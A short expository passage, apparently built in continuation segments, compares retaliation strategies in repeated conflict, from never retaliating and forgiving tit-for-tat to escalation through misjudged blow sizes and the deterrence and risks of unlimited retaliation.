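Never retaliating almost eliminates the risk of a feud but rewards deliberate attacks. It works best among players who are all known to be peaceful. It also has to be permanent, because opponents who wrongly expect restraint to last may provoke a war that neither side wanted.

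Retaliating and then forgiving loses very little in either column. Judging a proportionate response is harder when attacks vary in size. Suppose each side tries to match the last blow but sees it as 10% larger than it was. After ten exchanges, the blows are about 2.6 times their original size. Responding slightly less severely than seems fair would counter this, though an opponent could exploit it by making many attacks too small to answer.

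The threat of unlimited retaliation gives an opponent the strongest reason not to attack, if the opponent believes it. But unlimited retaliation turns an accident into a permanent conflict, and an opponent that expects such a conflict anyway may strike first.
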